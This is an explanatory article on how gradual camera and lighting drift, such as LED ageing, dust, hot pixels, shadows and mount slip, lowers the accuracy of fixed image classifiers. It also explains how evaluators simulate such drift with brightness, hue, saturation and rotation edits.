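# Gradual Camera and Lighting Drift and the Accuracy of Fixed Image Classifiers

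## Fixed classifiers and drifting cameras

An image classifier is a program that assigns each picture to one of a set of categories chosen in advance, such as species of animal or types of fault in a machine part. Engineers train it on pictures labeled with the correct category, connect it to a camera and, in many installations, never change it again. Over time, lamps dim and brackets work loose, so an object photographed in the third year looks slightly different from how it looked in the first. This slow change in how a camera and its lighting render the same scene is called camera drift. It can lower a classifier's accuracy, the share of pictures it labels correctly, even when neither the program nor the objects have changed.

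In a hypothetical but typical case, a camera over a packing-house conveyor belt feeds a classifier that sorts tomatoes into ripe, unripe and damaged. In the first week, the classifier gets nearly every tomato right. Over two years, the lamp loses much of its brightness and the camera's mount slips by a few degrees. A person watching the monitor could still sort the fruit easily. But in the camera's images, healthy skin under the dimmer lamp may now look much like bruised skin did when the lamp was new, and the classifier rejects more good tomatoes. The software raises no alarm because it is running exactly as it did on the first day.

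Factories can run into lighting problems early. *AI-Driven Collaborative Assembly Line Inspection* (2026) describes a defect-detection camera whose model performed worse because strong overhead lights cast reflections and shadows on metal and glass surfaces. The engineers added and moved lamps, fitted a polarising lens and trained the model on new pictures taken under the revised lighting. They were still setting up the system, so they were there to notice the problem.

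### What goes in and what comes out

A classifier receives a picture of a tomato as a grid of numbers, normally three for each point, one each for red, green and blue. *Data Models for Dataset Drift Controls in Machine Learning With Optical Images* (2022) describes how those numbers arise. The sensor records light as raw readings, and processing inside the camera or after it turns them into the finished colour image that the classifier takes in. Each stage can change the numbers. *Edge AI Deployment Beyond Models* (2026) points out that in industrial systems, a new exposure setting or a mismatch of colour formats alters the input even when the application's code stays the same.

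The classifier outputs a label and a confidence score, but a high score does not guarantee that the label is correct. *Automatically detecting data drift in machine learning classifiers* (Ackerman, Raz and colleagues, 2021) cites a well-known example in which a network correctly labelled a picture of a panda with about 60% confidence. After researchers added noise to the picture, the network labelled it a gibbon with more than 99% confidence.

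### Why so many classifiers stay as they are

A fixed classifier is an image classifier whose weights do not change after deployment. The weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine which label a picture receives. Researchers also call a fixed classifier static or frozen, or the "source model" when they compare it with a version adapted to new conditions.

Small devices are the clearest example of fixed classifiers. *What changes after deployment?* (Pavan, Pezzarossa and colleagues, 2026) surveys about 70 works on learning in microcontrollers, the single-chip computers inside sensors and wearables. The dominant practice has been to train a model on other hardware and use the device only to run predictions, largely because memory is limited. Finished weights can stay in flash storage, which the manufacturer writes once, but learning requires working memory to hold the weights,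 incoming data, intermediate results and stored examples all at once. These chips have roughly a megabyte of working memory.

Updating the classifier normally requires correct labels for the new pictures, and someone has to look at the tomatoes to provide them, so a bigger computer would not solve the problem. Ackerman and colleagues at IBM note that such labels may be expensive or arrive late, and that the experts who could supply them may not be available.

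Retraining also requires revalidation, which means testing the system again before anyone relies on it, because the new model may be worse than the old one. *Trimming the Risk* (2024), a work on inspection systems that retrain repeatedly, warns that training on drifted data does not guarantee a usable model even when the labels are right. Revalidation is even harder for devices that learn in the field, because they start work before anyone can validate the models they will learn.

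Updating can be quick when people and equipment are close by. *Deep learning guided image-based droplet sorting for on-demand selection and analysis* (2019) describes a camera-based droplet sorter whose operators corrected for drift by adding around 100 new images per class and retraining the network, all in under 30 minutes. But the sorter was a laboratory instrument, which is very different from a few thousand sealed cameras on customers' premises.

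Some researchers doubt that fixed classifiers are common. Li, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models*, a study of hidden attacks on image classifiers, write that deployed models "rarely if ever remain static". They use the claim to motivate their work but do not measure it. It also fits poorly with the survey of microcontrollers. The claim is probably truer of online services, where labelled data keeps arriving, than of a camera mounted above a conveyor belt. Even a model that its owner updates once a year is fixed between updates.

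### When the pictures change and the answers do not

Write X for a picture, Y for its correct label, and P_t(X, Y) for the probability of meeting that pair at time t. The probability splits into two factors:

P_t(X, Y) = P_t(Y | X) × P_t(X)

The factor P_t(X) describes which pictures arrive and how often. The factor P_t(Y | X) describes which label is correct once the picture is given. As the packing-house lamp dims, P_t(X) moves towards darker pictures, while a ripe tomato remains a ripe tomato. That is covariate shift: a change in the distribution of inputs while the correct label for each scene stays the same. ("Covariates" is the statistician's word for the inputs.)

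A change in what the labels mean is different from camera or lighting drift. Suppose the packing house's main customer decides that tomatoes with a tinge of orange now count as ripe. The pictures haven't changed, but some of the old answers are now wrong, and a new lamp won't fix them. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (Webb, Hyde and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a tax law that changes which taxpayers count as compliant.

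The textbook definition of covariate shift requires P_t(Y | X) to stay exactly constant, a condition that Webb and colleagues call "pure" covariate drift. Changes in a camera can violate this condition. If the window in front of the lens yellows, a half-ripe tomato may produce the same pixels that a riper one used to produce, so the correct label for those pixels changes even though the tomato is still half-ripe. This is why the definition above refers to scenes.

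Eastwood, Mason and colleagues (2021), in *Source-Free Adaptation to Measurement Shift via Bottom-Up Feature Restoration*, describe an image as X = m_E(L), where L is the underlying scene (the shapes and positions of the objects), E is the environment (the lighting and the properties of the camera), and m_E is the rendering that the environment applies to the scene. They call a change in only the measuring system "measurement shift". Camera drift is a slow form of measurement shift, which is itself a kind of covariate shift. *An explainable deep vision system for animal classification and detection* (2020) reports that a classifier deployed with cameras at fixed wildlife sites got worse because the background scenery, rather than the camera, slowly changed.

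Webb and colleagues define "concept drift" as any change in P_t(X, Y), which includes both a dimming lamp and a new definition of ripeness. Others reserve the term for changes in P_t(Y | X) and call a change in the inputs alone "virtual drift". Bayram, Ahmed and Kassler (2022) tabulate the competing terms in *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation*. Other names for virtual drift include "temporary drift", "sampling shift" and "feature change".

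The names often come with a mistaken claim that virtual drift is harmless, which is more troublesome than the names themselves. *A survey on learning from imbalanced data streams* (2022) states that virtual drift does not degrade a learned model, and IEEE's overview page *Concept drift* describes a changed relation between inputs and labels as the case that actually harms prediction. This would be right for a model that had learned the correct answer to every possible picture, but a trained network has learned only from the pictures it was given, and its training doesn't determine what it does with darker or crooked ones. Li and colleagues trained a network to read handwritten digits and then rotated the test images by 4 degrees at a time. The correct labels stayed the same, but without updates the network's accuracy fell from 99% to 46% in fifteen steps.

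### Two meanings of "gradual"

Research on data streams, where examples arrive one after another and a model must keep up, uses "gradual" in a way that outsiders are likely to misread. In the common usage, described by Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023) in *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift*, "incremental" drift means that the distribution changes smoothly over time. "Gradual" drift means that samples come from both the old distribution and the new one for a while, with shifting probabilities. The software library described in *stream-learn* (Ksieniewicz and Zyblewski, 2020) makes the same distinction when it generates artificial streams. Its gradual drift mixes samples from two unchanging sources, while its incremental drift changes the source itself in a series of barely noticeable steps.

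In the packing house, a lamp that dims week by week causes incremental drift, because each month's pictures are slightly darker than the previous month's. If the owner buys a second camera and switches between the two during a trial, using the new one more and more, the drift is gradual in the data-stream sense, because each picture comes from one camera or the other and only the proportions change.

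Researchers in the field use these terms differently. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) notes that some treat incremental drift as a type of gradual drift. Webb and colleagues call drift gradual when the distribution changes by no more than a set amount in any short period, incremental when it also moves steadily from the old state to the new, and "probabilistic" when the distribution is a mixture of the two.

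The difference affects whether a model can follow a drift by labelling new pictures for itself, a method that Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020) studied in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*. The method works when the change is smooth, because each picture has changed only slightly since the last update and the model still gets most labels right. When they instead blended in a growing share of pictures from the far end of the drift, the method did not help, because each of those pictures differed from the original ones by the full amount of the drift. From here on, "gradual" means smooth change, as it does in their paper and in everyday English.

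Gradual drift can reverse. Cleaning the lens or replacing a lamp partly restores the earlier image, and daylight from a window rises and falls with the seasons. Researchers who study data streams call the return of an earlier state recurring drift.

### Brightness, hue, saturation and rotation

Changes in brightness, hue and saturation, together with rotation, cover much of what happens to a drifting camera's pictures, and experimenters can simulate each of them on a computer. Brightness is how light or dark the whole picture is. Hue is a colour's position on the colour wheel, so a shift in hue might move red towards orange or green towards blue. Saturation is the strength of a colour, and a picture that loses most of its saturation looks nearly grey. Rotation turns the picture about its centre.

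People allow for all four without noticing. A classifier has to learn this tolerance in training, usually through augmentation, which means training on randomly altered copies of images. Ackerman and colleagues observe that a rotated picture of a dog is still labeled "dog" and that training data should include such pictures but often does not. (Factory engineers also say "augment" when they add new photographs.) Augmentation takes place before deployment, so the resulting classifier can still be fixed.

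Test-time adaptation updates a deployed model on the unlabelled images it receives, so the classifier is no longer fixed. In Eastwood and colleagues' method, the developers store a summary of the features that the network computed on its original data. After deployment, the early part of the network adjusts until its features on the new images match that summary, while the final step from features to label stays the same. This requires no new labels, but the device must have enough computing power for the updates, and the owner must accept a model that changes without supervision.

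### Launch accuracy and year three

Accuracy at launch is normally measured on test pictures that the same camera took, under the same lamps and in the same weeks as the training pictures, so it covers only one state of the equipment. One module of the assembly-line system in *AI-Driven Collaborative Assembly Line Inspection* came close to 100% on its validation set. The paper attributes this partly to the stable geometry of the camera in its cell, which would be lost if the mount slipped.

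How far a classifier's accuracy then falls depends on what changes and by how much. Li and colleagues' digit reader fell from 99% to 46% after fifteen steps of 4 degrees. Another of their networks, which sorted small colour photographs into ten kinds of object, fell from 92% to 74% after fifteen small shifts of hue. These results don't predict how accuracy would fall in a packing house, because the tasks and kinds of drift differ and the digit reader's steps add up to 60 degrees, more than any mount is likely to slip unnoticed. However, ranking the two networks by their accuracy at launch would have given the wrong order for their accuracy after drift.

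Changes in the camera sometimes barely reduce a fixed classifier's accuracy. The builders of the droplet sorter varied the camera's exposure time and gain and found no drop in performance as long as the sensor stayed below saturation, the point at which it can register no more light. They attribute this to normalising each image before it reaches the network. A launch test never varies the exposure, so it cannot be used to distinguish such a system from a fragile one.

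School portraits taken over several decades provide some evidence, though the people in them changed along with the cameras. Kumar and colleagues trained a model to tell male from female pupils in American yearbook photographs from 1905 to 1935. It scored 98% on other photographs from those years and 75% on photographs from 1969 to 1973. *Drift Happens* (2026) compared several network designs on a yearbook task and found that the designs with the highest accuracy on their training period were not the ones whose accuracy fell least afterwards. The design with the smallest fall lost only 7.1 percentage points on later years, but it had started at 62.3%. A launch test measures only starting accuracy, so a buyer who cares about accuracy in the third year also needs to know how fast it declines.

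## How ageing, dust, shadow and movement change the image

How fast a fixed classifier's accuracy declines depends partly on how fast its equipment changes, and the parts of a camera installation age at very different speeds. In the packing house, light leaves the lamp, reflects off a tomato, passes through a protective cover and a lens, and lands on the sensor. A processor then turns the sensor's readings into the finished picture. A simplified formula follows the light along this path:

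v = G × w × (L × R × T + S)

Here v is the value of one colour (red, green or blue) at one point in the picture. L is the light of that colour falling on the matching point of the scene, R is the share that the object reflects, and T is the share of the reflected light that passes through the cover, the lens and the sensor's colour filter. S is stray light from elsewhere. The camera multiplies the total by G, which combines exposure time, lens opening and amplification, and by w, a correction for the tint of the light. Real cameras also adjust brightness nonlinearly and compress the file, which the formula leaves out.

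Only R is a property of the tomato. Camera drift is a change in any of the other terms, or in where each point of the scene lands on the sensor.

### Lamps

A white LED is a blue light source under a layer of phosphor, which converts part of the blue light into other colours so that the mixture looks white. Its output falls roughly exponentially, and the share remaining after t hours is B × e^(−αt), where B is close to 1 and α is the decay rate. Davis and Hansen (2020), in *Lumen and Chromaticity Maintenance Behavior of Light-Emitting Diode (LED) Packages*, fitted this curve to 223 sets of test data from LED manufacturers. In 96% of them, α was below 6 per million hours. At that rate, an LED would take nearly 60,000 hours to fall to 70% of its initial output, and one that runs day and night would lose about 10% in two years.

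Those figures are partly extrapolation, since the industry's rules allow engineers to project up to six times the length of the test. They also cover only the LED component, not the electronics and optics of a finished lamp. For complete lamps, the best evidence is Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Lumen and Chromaticity Maintenance of LED PAR38 Lamps Operated in Steady-State Conditions* (2014). The laboratory ran 32 models of LED spotlight continuously for 13,925 hours, about 19 months, in air at 45°C. The LED lamps that survived gave 94% of their original light on average. In the same rig, compact fluorescent lamps gave 68% and ceramic metal halide lamps 62%, while halogen lamps typically fell to about 80% before they burned out.

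The LED models varied widely around the average. The worst had fallen to 74% of its initial output, while four gave at least as much light as at the start. The manufacturer's rated lifetime showed no correlation with the output that remained. The laboratory bought these lamps in 2012, so current ones may do better. However, it never switched them on and off as a factory would, and switching speeds up wear. Still, a lamp that loses a large part of its light in two years, as the one in the packing house did, is more likely to be an older type, a poor LED model or dirty than to be a clean, typical LED.

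Lamps also fail outright, as 13 of the laboratory's 160 LED lamps did, probably because of their electronics. Replacing a lamp restores the brightness immediately, but the new lamp's tint may differ slightly from the old one's.

An LED's tint can shift in several directions as the LED ages. Davis and Hansen link a shift towards yellow to phosphor peeling away from the light source, a shift towards blue to cracks in the silicone around it, and shifts towards green or red to changes in the phosphor itself. The direction can also reverse. One warm white module in their review shifted towards red for 2,500 hours, then towards green for the rest of a 20,000-hour test. Higher temperature or current changed when the shifts happened but generally not their order. When Davis and Hansen checked the standard method for projecting these shifts, it usually gave a reasonable or overcautious estimate of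 their size but often got the direction wrong.

Most LEDs shift only slightly in colour. Engineers measure the shift as a distance on a standard colour diagram, and only two of the 32 spotlight models moved further than 0.007, the limit in the American Energy Star programme. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory notes that people readily see a difference this large between two lamps side by side, but may miss it when every lamp in a room shifts together over several years. LightNOW (2020), a lighting trade publication, reports generally good colour stability in tests of up to 8,000 hours at high temperature and humidity, but adds that violet LEDs, which some makers include to improve colour, can make a lamp's optics age faster.

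A hue shift only roughly approximates the effect of a tinted lamp. If a lamp turns yellow, the blue values fall everywhere, and a white label on the conveyor belt turns yellow too. A hue shift moves every colour the same distance around the colour wheel, which leaves the white label white because white and grey have no position on the wheel.

### Dirt on the lamp

Dirt can reduce light output as much as the ageing of the LED does. Davis, Wilkerson and Kinzey (2019), in *Luminaire Dirt Depreciation (LDD)*, took down seven outdoor LED fittings from an airport, a bridge and a desert border post. A laboratory measured each one dirty, cleaned it and measured it again to separate the effect of dirt from that of ageing. Dirt had removed about 2% of the light after 7 months, 4% to 5% after 14 months, 7% to 9% after 20 months and 11% to 14% after 56 months. These losses don't form a single curve,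 because the 20-month fittings came from the desert and the 14- and 56-month ones from the bridge.

Other field figures are similar. "Study Confirms the Need to Keep LEDs Clean", in *Lighting Design & Specification*, gives yearly losses of 1% to 3.8%, depending on the lamp's optics. The Virginia Transportation Research Council tested six types of LED road light and found an average loss of 6% over their first two years of operation.

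Indoors, light loss depends more on how dirty the surroundings are than on the lamp. The lighting industry's handbook estimates the share of light that remains after t months as e^(−At^B), where A and B depend on the type of fitting and the dirtiness of the room. For one class of open fitting at 20 months, the formula gives a loss of 9% in clean surroundings, 19% in moderate ones and 37% in dirty ones. The formula may overestimate the loss. Davis and colleagues cite a three-year study of offices, schools and shops that found a loss of 11% where the handbook's prediction was 20% to 25%, and a library that lost 29% where the prediction was more than 40%. Even so, a dusty packing house could plausibly lose more light to dirt in two years than to the ageing of a good LED.

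Cleaning restores most of this light, so the brightness of the scene falls slowly and then jumps with each cleaning. According to LightNOW (2017), an alcohol solution or mild detergent restores more light than a dry wipe or plain water.

Dirt also changes where the light goes. The two desert fittings had lost 7% and 9% of their total output, but their light had dropped by 27% in the direction where it was originally strongest and risen by 16% and 21% straight down, because the dirt scattered the beam. Under such a lamp, part of a camera's view would get darker while another part got brighter, and no single brightness factor can reproduce that. The colour of the light seems to have stayed the same, since the U.S. Department of Energy (2015) had measured changed light levels at the same site after 2,500 hours of operation but no shift in colour.

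### Covers and lenses

Dust also collects on the window through which the camera views the scene. The lamp studies are only a rough guide to how quickly this happens, because they tested outdoor fittings with bare plastic optics, whereas a camera's window may be glass, face another way or sit behind a hood. To measure the rate, an operator has to photograph a fixed target before and after cleaning.

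In the formula, dust lowers T and raises S, because some of the light it deflects still reaches the sensor, but in the wrong place. If a bright patch has a value of 80 and a dark patch beside it has a value of 20, their contrast (the difference divided by the sum) is 0.60. If the lamp loses half its output, the values become 40 and 10 and the contrast is still 0.60. But if dust blocks a tenth of the light and adds 10 units of scattered light across the picture, the values become 82 and 28, and the contrast falls to 0.49. The picture is slightly brighter on average, but a bruise stands out less from the healthy skin around it. The scattered light also lowers saturation, because it adds roughly the same amount to red, green and blue.

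Dirt may also cover only part of the window. Decker, Thon and colleagues (2024), in *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance*, give speckles on a camera lens as an example of a change that affects only some areas of an image. They point out that a model may depend heavily on one area and hardly at all on another, so the harm depends on where the speckle is. Dust on a window far in front of the lens usually appears as a soft smudge because it is out of focus, while dust close to the sensor leaves a sharper spot.

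Sunlight and heat can slowly yellow clear plastic so that it absorbs more blue light, which darkens the picture a little and tints it yellow. Unlike dirt, yellowing can't be wiped off. The lamp measurements above don't show how fast plastic yellows, because the fittings that lost light to dirt recovered when the laboratory cleaned them. The speed depends on the plastic and how much sun it gets.

### Sensors

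Sensors develop faults in individual pixels. *Strategies for Robust Image Classification* (Cavey, Dolan and Stock, 2020) distinguishes dead pixels, which stay black; stuck pixels, which show a false colour; and hot pixels, which appear too bright because of excess electrical charge. *Improved correction for hot pixels in digital imagers* (Chapman, Thomas and colleagues, 2014) found that hot pixels are the main defect in digital cameras and accumulate at a nearly constant rate over the camera's life. *Image Degradation due to Interacting Adjacent Hot Pixels* attributes them to cosmic rays, so even an undisturbed camera will develop them.

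The rate depends strongly on the design of the sensor. Chapman, Thomas and colleagues (2013), in *Empirical formula for rates of hot pixel defects*, compared sensors by the density of their defects. For CMOS sensors, the type in phones and most current cameras, they fitted this relation:

defect density ∝ (pixel size)^(−3.07) × (ISO)^0.5

Halving the width of a pixel multiplies the density of defects by about 8, and quadrupling the ISO, the camera's sensitivity setting, doubles it. In CCDs, an older type of sensor, the density varies as pixel width to the power −2.25 and ISO to the power 0.69, so halving the pixel width multiplies it by a little under 5.

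*What Creates Noticeable Defects on Digital Imagers?* (Meneses, 2021) shows that a camera's own processing enlarges the bright points caused by hot pixels. Each pixel on a typical sensor records only one colour, and the processor estimates the other two from neighbouring pixels, a step called demosaicing. One false reading therefore distorts the pixels around it, and JPEG compression spreads the error further. Two hot pixels within the same five-by-five square do much more harm than two that lie far apart. Such pairs appear surprisingly early, because ten times as many hot pixels make about a hundred times as many possible pairs. The result is a permanent scatter of coloured specks, which doesn't correspond to a change in brightness, hue, saturation or rotation.

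The tiny colour filters on the sensor can fade as well. A faded red filter lets in some green and blue light, so the three colour readings become more alike and the picture looks paler. This fading would be the closest physical match to a loss of saturation, but none of the hot-pixel work gives a rate for it, so those results can't be used to convert a simulated fall in saturation into years of filter ageing.

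### Shadows and mounts

A shadow lowers L in part of the frame. If someone parks a rack beside the conveyor or puts up a building opposite an outdoor camera, one region of the image is darker from then on and has a new edge. Outdoors, the shaded region also turns slightly blue, because the light reaching it comes from the sky.

A new structure appears suddenly, but its shadow changes with the hour and the season. At a latitude of 50 degrees, the midday sun is about 63 degrees above the horizon in midsummer and 17 degrees in midwinter. A wall 3 metres high casts a midday shadow 1.5 metres long in June and 10 metres long in December. If the wall goes up in June, its shadow may not reach the camera's view until autumn, when the wall no longer seems new. Shadows have no general rate of change because they depend on what people build and where.

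Mounts can slip gradually as vibration loosens a screw, or jump when a forklift hits the bracket. Heat and cold also make metal brackets expand and contract, which can move the view slightly over a day or a year. The lamp and sensor studies don't cover mounts, so an evaluator who assumes a yearly rate of slip needs a measurement from the site to support it.

The picture rotates without any other change only when the camera turns about the line along which it looks. If a lens sees 60 degrees across a picture 1,920 pixels wide, turning the camera 1 degree to one side shifts the middle of the scene by about 29 pixels. Perspective changes too. If this camera looks straight down at the belt and then tips sideways by 5 degrees, tomatoes at one edge of the picture appear about 11% larger than identical tomatoes at the opposite edge, because they are closer to the camera along its new line of sight.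 Rotating the image can neither reproduce nor undo this difference. If the camera slides along its rail, nearby objects shift more than distant ones, and parts of the background that were hidden behind them come into view.

### Matching causes to image changes

The table below gives the image parameter that most closely matches each cause. Most causes affect more than one parameter, and several affect something outside the usual four.

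| Cause | Image parameter | Likely direction | Time course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp loses output | Brightness | Darker | Steady; sudden reset when someone replaces the lamp |
| Lamp changes tint | Hue, saturation | Towards yellow, blue, green or red | Slow and sometimes reverses; sudden reset with a new lamp |
| Dirt on the lamp | Brightness, evenness of lighting | Darker overall; some areas may brighten | Steady; reset by cleaning |
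| Dust on the camera's cover | Brightness, saturation, contrast | Paler and hazier, often darker | Steady; reset by cleaning |
| Yellowed cover or lens | Hue, brightness | Yellower and darker | Steady; cleaning does not help |
| Hot pixels | None of the four | More bright or coloured specks | Steady and permanent |
| Faded colour filters | Saturation, hue | Paler | Steady and permanent |
| New structure casts a shadow | Brightness in part of the frame | Darker, with a new edge | Sudden, then daily and seasonal |
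| Mount slips | Rotation, position, perspective | Either way; a heavy camera tends to sag | Steady or in small steps |
| Something knocks the mount | Rotation, position, perspective | Either way | Sudden; lasts until someone realigns it |

### What automatic settings hide

Many cameras compensate for some of these changes automatically. Automatic exposure measures the picture's brightness, often as an average over the frame, and adjusts G to keep that brightness near a target. When the lamp dims, the camera lengthens the exposure, opens the lens wider or amplifies the signal more, so the finished picture stays as bright as before.

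The camera can compensate for fading light only until it reaches its longest usable exposure. Suppose the packing-house camera starts with an exposure of 8 milliseconds, the speed of the belt limits exposure to 10 milliseconds, and the lens opening and amplification are fixed. The camera can then make up for a fall in light to 80% of the original level. If the LED decays at a rate of 6 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, runs day and night, and loses another 3.8% a year to dirt, the light reaches 80% after about two years and five months. Until then, the pictures show almost no loss of brightness. Afterwards they darken month by month, even though the light is fading no faster than before. A simulation in which brightness falls steadily from the first day would be wrong for this camera in both periods.

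The compensation also has side effects. As Cavey and colleagues describe, higher sensitivity adds noise, a longer exposure blurs anything that moves, and a wider lens opening leaves less of the scene in focus. A longer exposure also increases the excess brightness of hot pixels. A dimming lamp can therefore add noise, blur and specks to the images the classifier receives while hardly changing their average brightness.

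Automatic exposure handles a shadow badly because G applies to the whole frame, so correcting for the shadow also brightens the areas outside it. If a shadow halves the light over half of an evenly lit picture, the average brightness falls to 75%, and the camera multiplies every value by 1.33 to restore it. The shaded half ends up at 67% of its old brightness and the sunlit half at 133%. Values above the sensor's maximum are cut off, which is called clipping, so pale objects in full sun may turn featureless white.

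Automatic white balance corrects tint, much as automatic exposure corrects brightness. It adjusts w separately for red, green and blue so that neutral surfaces look grey, often by assuming that the colours in the scene average out to grey. It can hide the slow yellowing of a lamp or cover for years. But it can't correct two different tints at once, such as those from an old yellow lamp at one end of the belt and a new white one at the other. Its range is also limited, and when very little blue light reaches the sensor, multiplying the blue readings multiplies their noise too. Because it sets w from the content of the picture, a belt full of red tomatoes may change the colours even when the lamp hasn't changed.

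An engineer can switch both functions off, in which case the pictures get darker as soon as the lamp starts to fade. If they stay on, the fading still shows in the camera's settings. In the packing-house example, the exposure time rises from 8 to 10 milliseconds over 29 months, so a camera that stores the exposure time with each picture records the fading long before the pictures get darker.

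## How camera drift is simulated

A lamp can take years to fade, and few operators keep labelled pictures from every stage of its decline. Evaluators therefore usually simulate drift by editing copies of good pictures from the start of a deployment to look as if an older or more crooked camera had taken them. For the packing-house classifier, an evaluator might photograph 2,000 tomatoes in the first week, label the pictures, and keep them out of the training data. The evaluator would then make 24 edited copies of the whole set, one for each month of a two-year deployment.

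In symbols, the edited picture at step t is

x_t = T(x; θ_t)

Here x is the original picture, T is the transformation (a rotation, for example) and θ_t is the drift parameter, which sets the size of the change at step t. The drift schedule is the rule that gives θ_t for each t, and the ordered series of edited test sets is a drift sequence. The evaluator runs the fixed classifier on each set and scores its predictions against the original labels, which covariate shift doesn't change. Because the same 2,000 tomatoes appear at every step, a fall in accuracy can't come from a harder batch of fruit.

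After large edits, the labels may no longer fit the images. A ripe tomato looks green after a hue shift of 100 degrees, and a handwritten 6 turned upside down reads as a 9. The original label is still correct for the scene, but nobody could tell that from the edited image alone. A sensible check is to look through the most heavily edited images and end the schedule before people start to mislabel them.

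### Schedules

Every schedule starts from θ_0, the value that leaves the picture unchanged. θ_0 is 0 for an angle or a hue shift and 1 for a factor that multiplies brightness or saturation. Four simple rules cover most of the patterns of drift over time that lamps, dirt and mounts produce.

| Schedule | Rule | Packing-house example |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | θ_t = θ_0 + r × t | The mount slips 0.125 degrees a month and reaches 3 degrees after 24 months |
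| Stepped | θ_t = θ_0 + d × floor(t / k) | The mount slips half a degree every 4 months |
| Random walk | θ_t = θ_(t−1) + ε_t | Vibration moves the mount a little each month, in either direction |
| Cyclic | θ_t = θ_0 + A × sin(2πt / P) | Window light raises and lowers brightness by 10% over 12 months |

In the stepped rule, "floor" means rounding down to a whole number. In the random walk, ε_t is a random amount with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ, so after t steps the parameter is typically about σ√t from its starting point. Monthly shifts with a standard deviation of 0.6 degrees would typically leave the mount about 2.9 degrees off after two years. In some runs, though, the mount would end up almost level, so an evaluator who uses a random walk has to repeat it several times.

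Schedules can also be combined. The simulation of a camera near a window might include a linear fall in brightness for the lamp, a seasonal cycle, and a partial return towards 1 whenever someone cleans the lens.

The drift schedule affects only when a fixed classifier reaches each level of accuracy. Earlier pictures don't affect how it classifies later ones, so its accuracy on pictures tilted by 3 degrees is the same whether the mount slipped slowly or a forklift hit it. An evaluator can therefore measure accuracy once at each angle and then apply any schedule to the results. This doesn't work for a model that updates itself, because earlier pictures change its weights.

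### One pixel through three colour changes

A pixel's red, green and blue values usually run from 0 to 255. To change hue or saturation, software first converts these to HSV, which stands for hue, saturation and value. Let R, G and B be the three colour values, M the largest of them, m the smallest, and C = M − m. Then:

V = M / 255

S = C / M

H = 60° × (G − B) / C, when red is largest

H = 60° × (2 + (B − R) / C), when green is largest

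H = 60° × (4 + (R − G) / C), when blue is largest

If H is negative, the software adds 360°. Pure red lies at 0°, yellow at 60°, green at 120° and blue at 240°. A grey pixel has C = 0, so its saturation is 0 and it has no hue.

An orange pixel from the side of a half-ripe tomato might have red 200, green 120 and blue 60. Then M is 200 and C is 140, so the saturation is 140/200 = 0.70 and the hue is 60° × 60/140 = 25.7°.

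**Brightness.** Scaling brightness by a factor b multiplies all three values and cuts off anything above the top of the range:

v′ = min(255, b × v)

Multiplying each channel by b leaves hue and saturation unchanged as long as no channel exceeds 255, because both are ratios and b cancels out. With b = 1.4, the orange pixel should become (280, 168, 84), but red is clipped to 255, which gives (255, 168, 84). This changes the hue to about 29.5° and the saturation to 0.67, although the adjustment was meant to affect only brightness. Red reaches 255 at b = 1.275, and clipping starts above that value. Green reaches 255 at b = 2.125, when the pixel is yellow, and blue at b = 4.25, when it is white.

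Clipping also destroys information. Dividing (255, 168, 84) by 1.4 gives (182, 120, 60), which has less red than the original. Darkening by a factor between 0 and 1 never clips, but rounding removes fine gradations. At b = 0.1, every value from 196 to 204 becomes 20. A network that tolerates brightening by a given percentage may therefore not tolerate darkening by the same percentage, or vice versa.

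**Hue.** A hue shift of δ degrees moves every coloured pixel round the colour wheel:

H′ = (H + δ) mod 360°

"Mod 360°" means the hue scale wraps round, so a hue of 350° shifted by 30° becomes 20°. Shifting the orange pixel by 30° gives a hue of 55.7°. The software keeps M and m unchanged and recalculates the middle value. Red is still the largest and blue the smallest, so green becomes 60 + 140 × 55.7/60 = 190. The new pixel is (200, 190, 60), a strong yellow.

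The hue shift makes the pixel look lighter, although V has not changed. Its grey value, calculated with the common formula 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B, rises from 137 to 178. The formula gives green the most weight because human eyes are most sensitive to it. A hue shift can therefore change the pattern of light and dark in a picture, including in a black-and-white copy.

Because hue is circular, a linear schedule moves the colours away from the original and then back towards it. At 10° a step, they are furthest from the original after 18 steps and return to it after 36. Averages must also account for hue being circular. The average of 350° and 10° is 0°, a red, but ordinary arithmetic gives 180°, the opposite colour.

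**Saturation.** Two calculations go by this name, and they give different pictures. In HSV, the software multiplies S by a factor s, caps it at 1 and leaves H and V alone. Halving the saturation of the orange pixel this way gives (200, 160, 130). PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, instead blends each colour value with the pixel's grey value g:

v′ = s × v + (1 − s) × g, clipped to the range 0 to 255

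With s = 0.5 and g = 137, the same pixel becomes about (169, 129, 99). The blend keeps the pixel's grey value at 137, while the HSV calculation raises it to 169. Using the HSV calculation to imitate fading colour filters therefore also lightens the picture, so a report of a drift test should give the formula as well as the factor.

With the blend, factors above 1 quickly push channel values outside the 0–255 range. At s = 4, the orange pixel gets a red value of 389 and a blue value of −171. Clipping changes the pixel to (255, 69, 0) and shifts its hue from 25.7° to 16°, towards red.

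### Rotation, blur and empty corners

To rotate a picture, software works backwards. It takes each position in the new picture, calculates where that point lay in the original and copies the colour from there. If p′ and q′ are the horizontal and vertical distances from the centre in the new picture, with q′ measured upwards, then for an anticlockwise turn of φ degrees the original position is:

p = p′ × cos φ + q′ × sin φ

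q = −p′ × sin φ + q′ × cos φ

The result usually falls between pixels. Bilinear interpolation, a common solution, takes a weighted average of the four surrounding pixels. If the point lies a fraction a of the way across and a fraction c of the way up, then:

v = (1 − a)(1 − c) × v_bottom-left + a(1 − c) × v_bottom-right + (1 − a)c × v_top-left + ac × v_top-right

Interpolating halfway across a sharp edge between pixel values of 200 and 60 gives 130, so the rotation slightly blurs the picture. If an evaluator rotates the picture by 2 degrees, saves the result and rotates it again, each step adds blur, which may account for part of any drop in the classifier's accuracy. Starting from the original picture each time avoids this build-up and, when the transformation is a change of brightness, also prevents clipping from accumulating.

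Nearest-neighbour interpolation copies the closest pixel. It keeps edges sharp but makes them jagged, and in a small picture it can cancel most of a small rotation. When a picture 32 pixels wide turns by 2 degrees, every pixel in the central block of 28 by 28 moves by less than half a pixel both horizontally and vertically. Rounding puts all of them back where they were, so only the border changes.

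Rotation also leaves corners with nothing to copy. For a square picture and an angle up to 90 degrees, the empty share of the frame is

(sin φ + cos φ − 1) / (sin φ + cos φ + 1)

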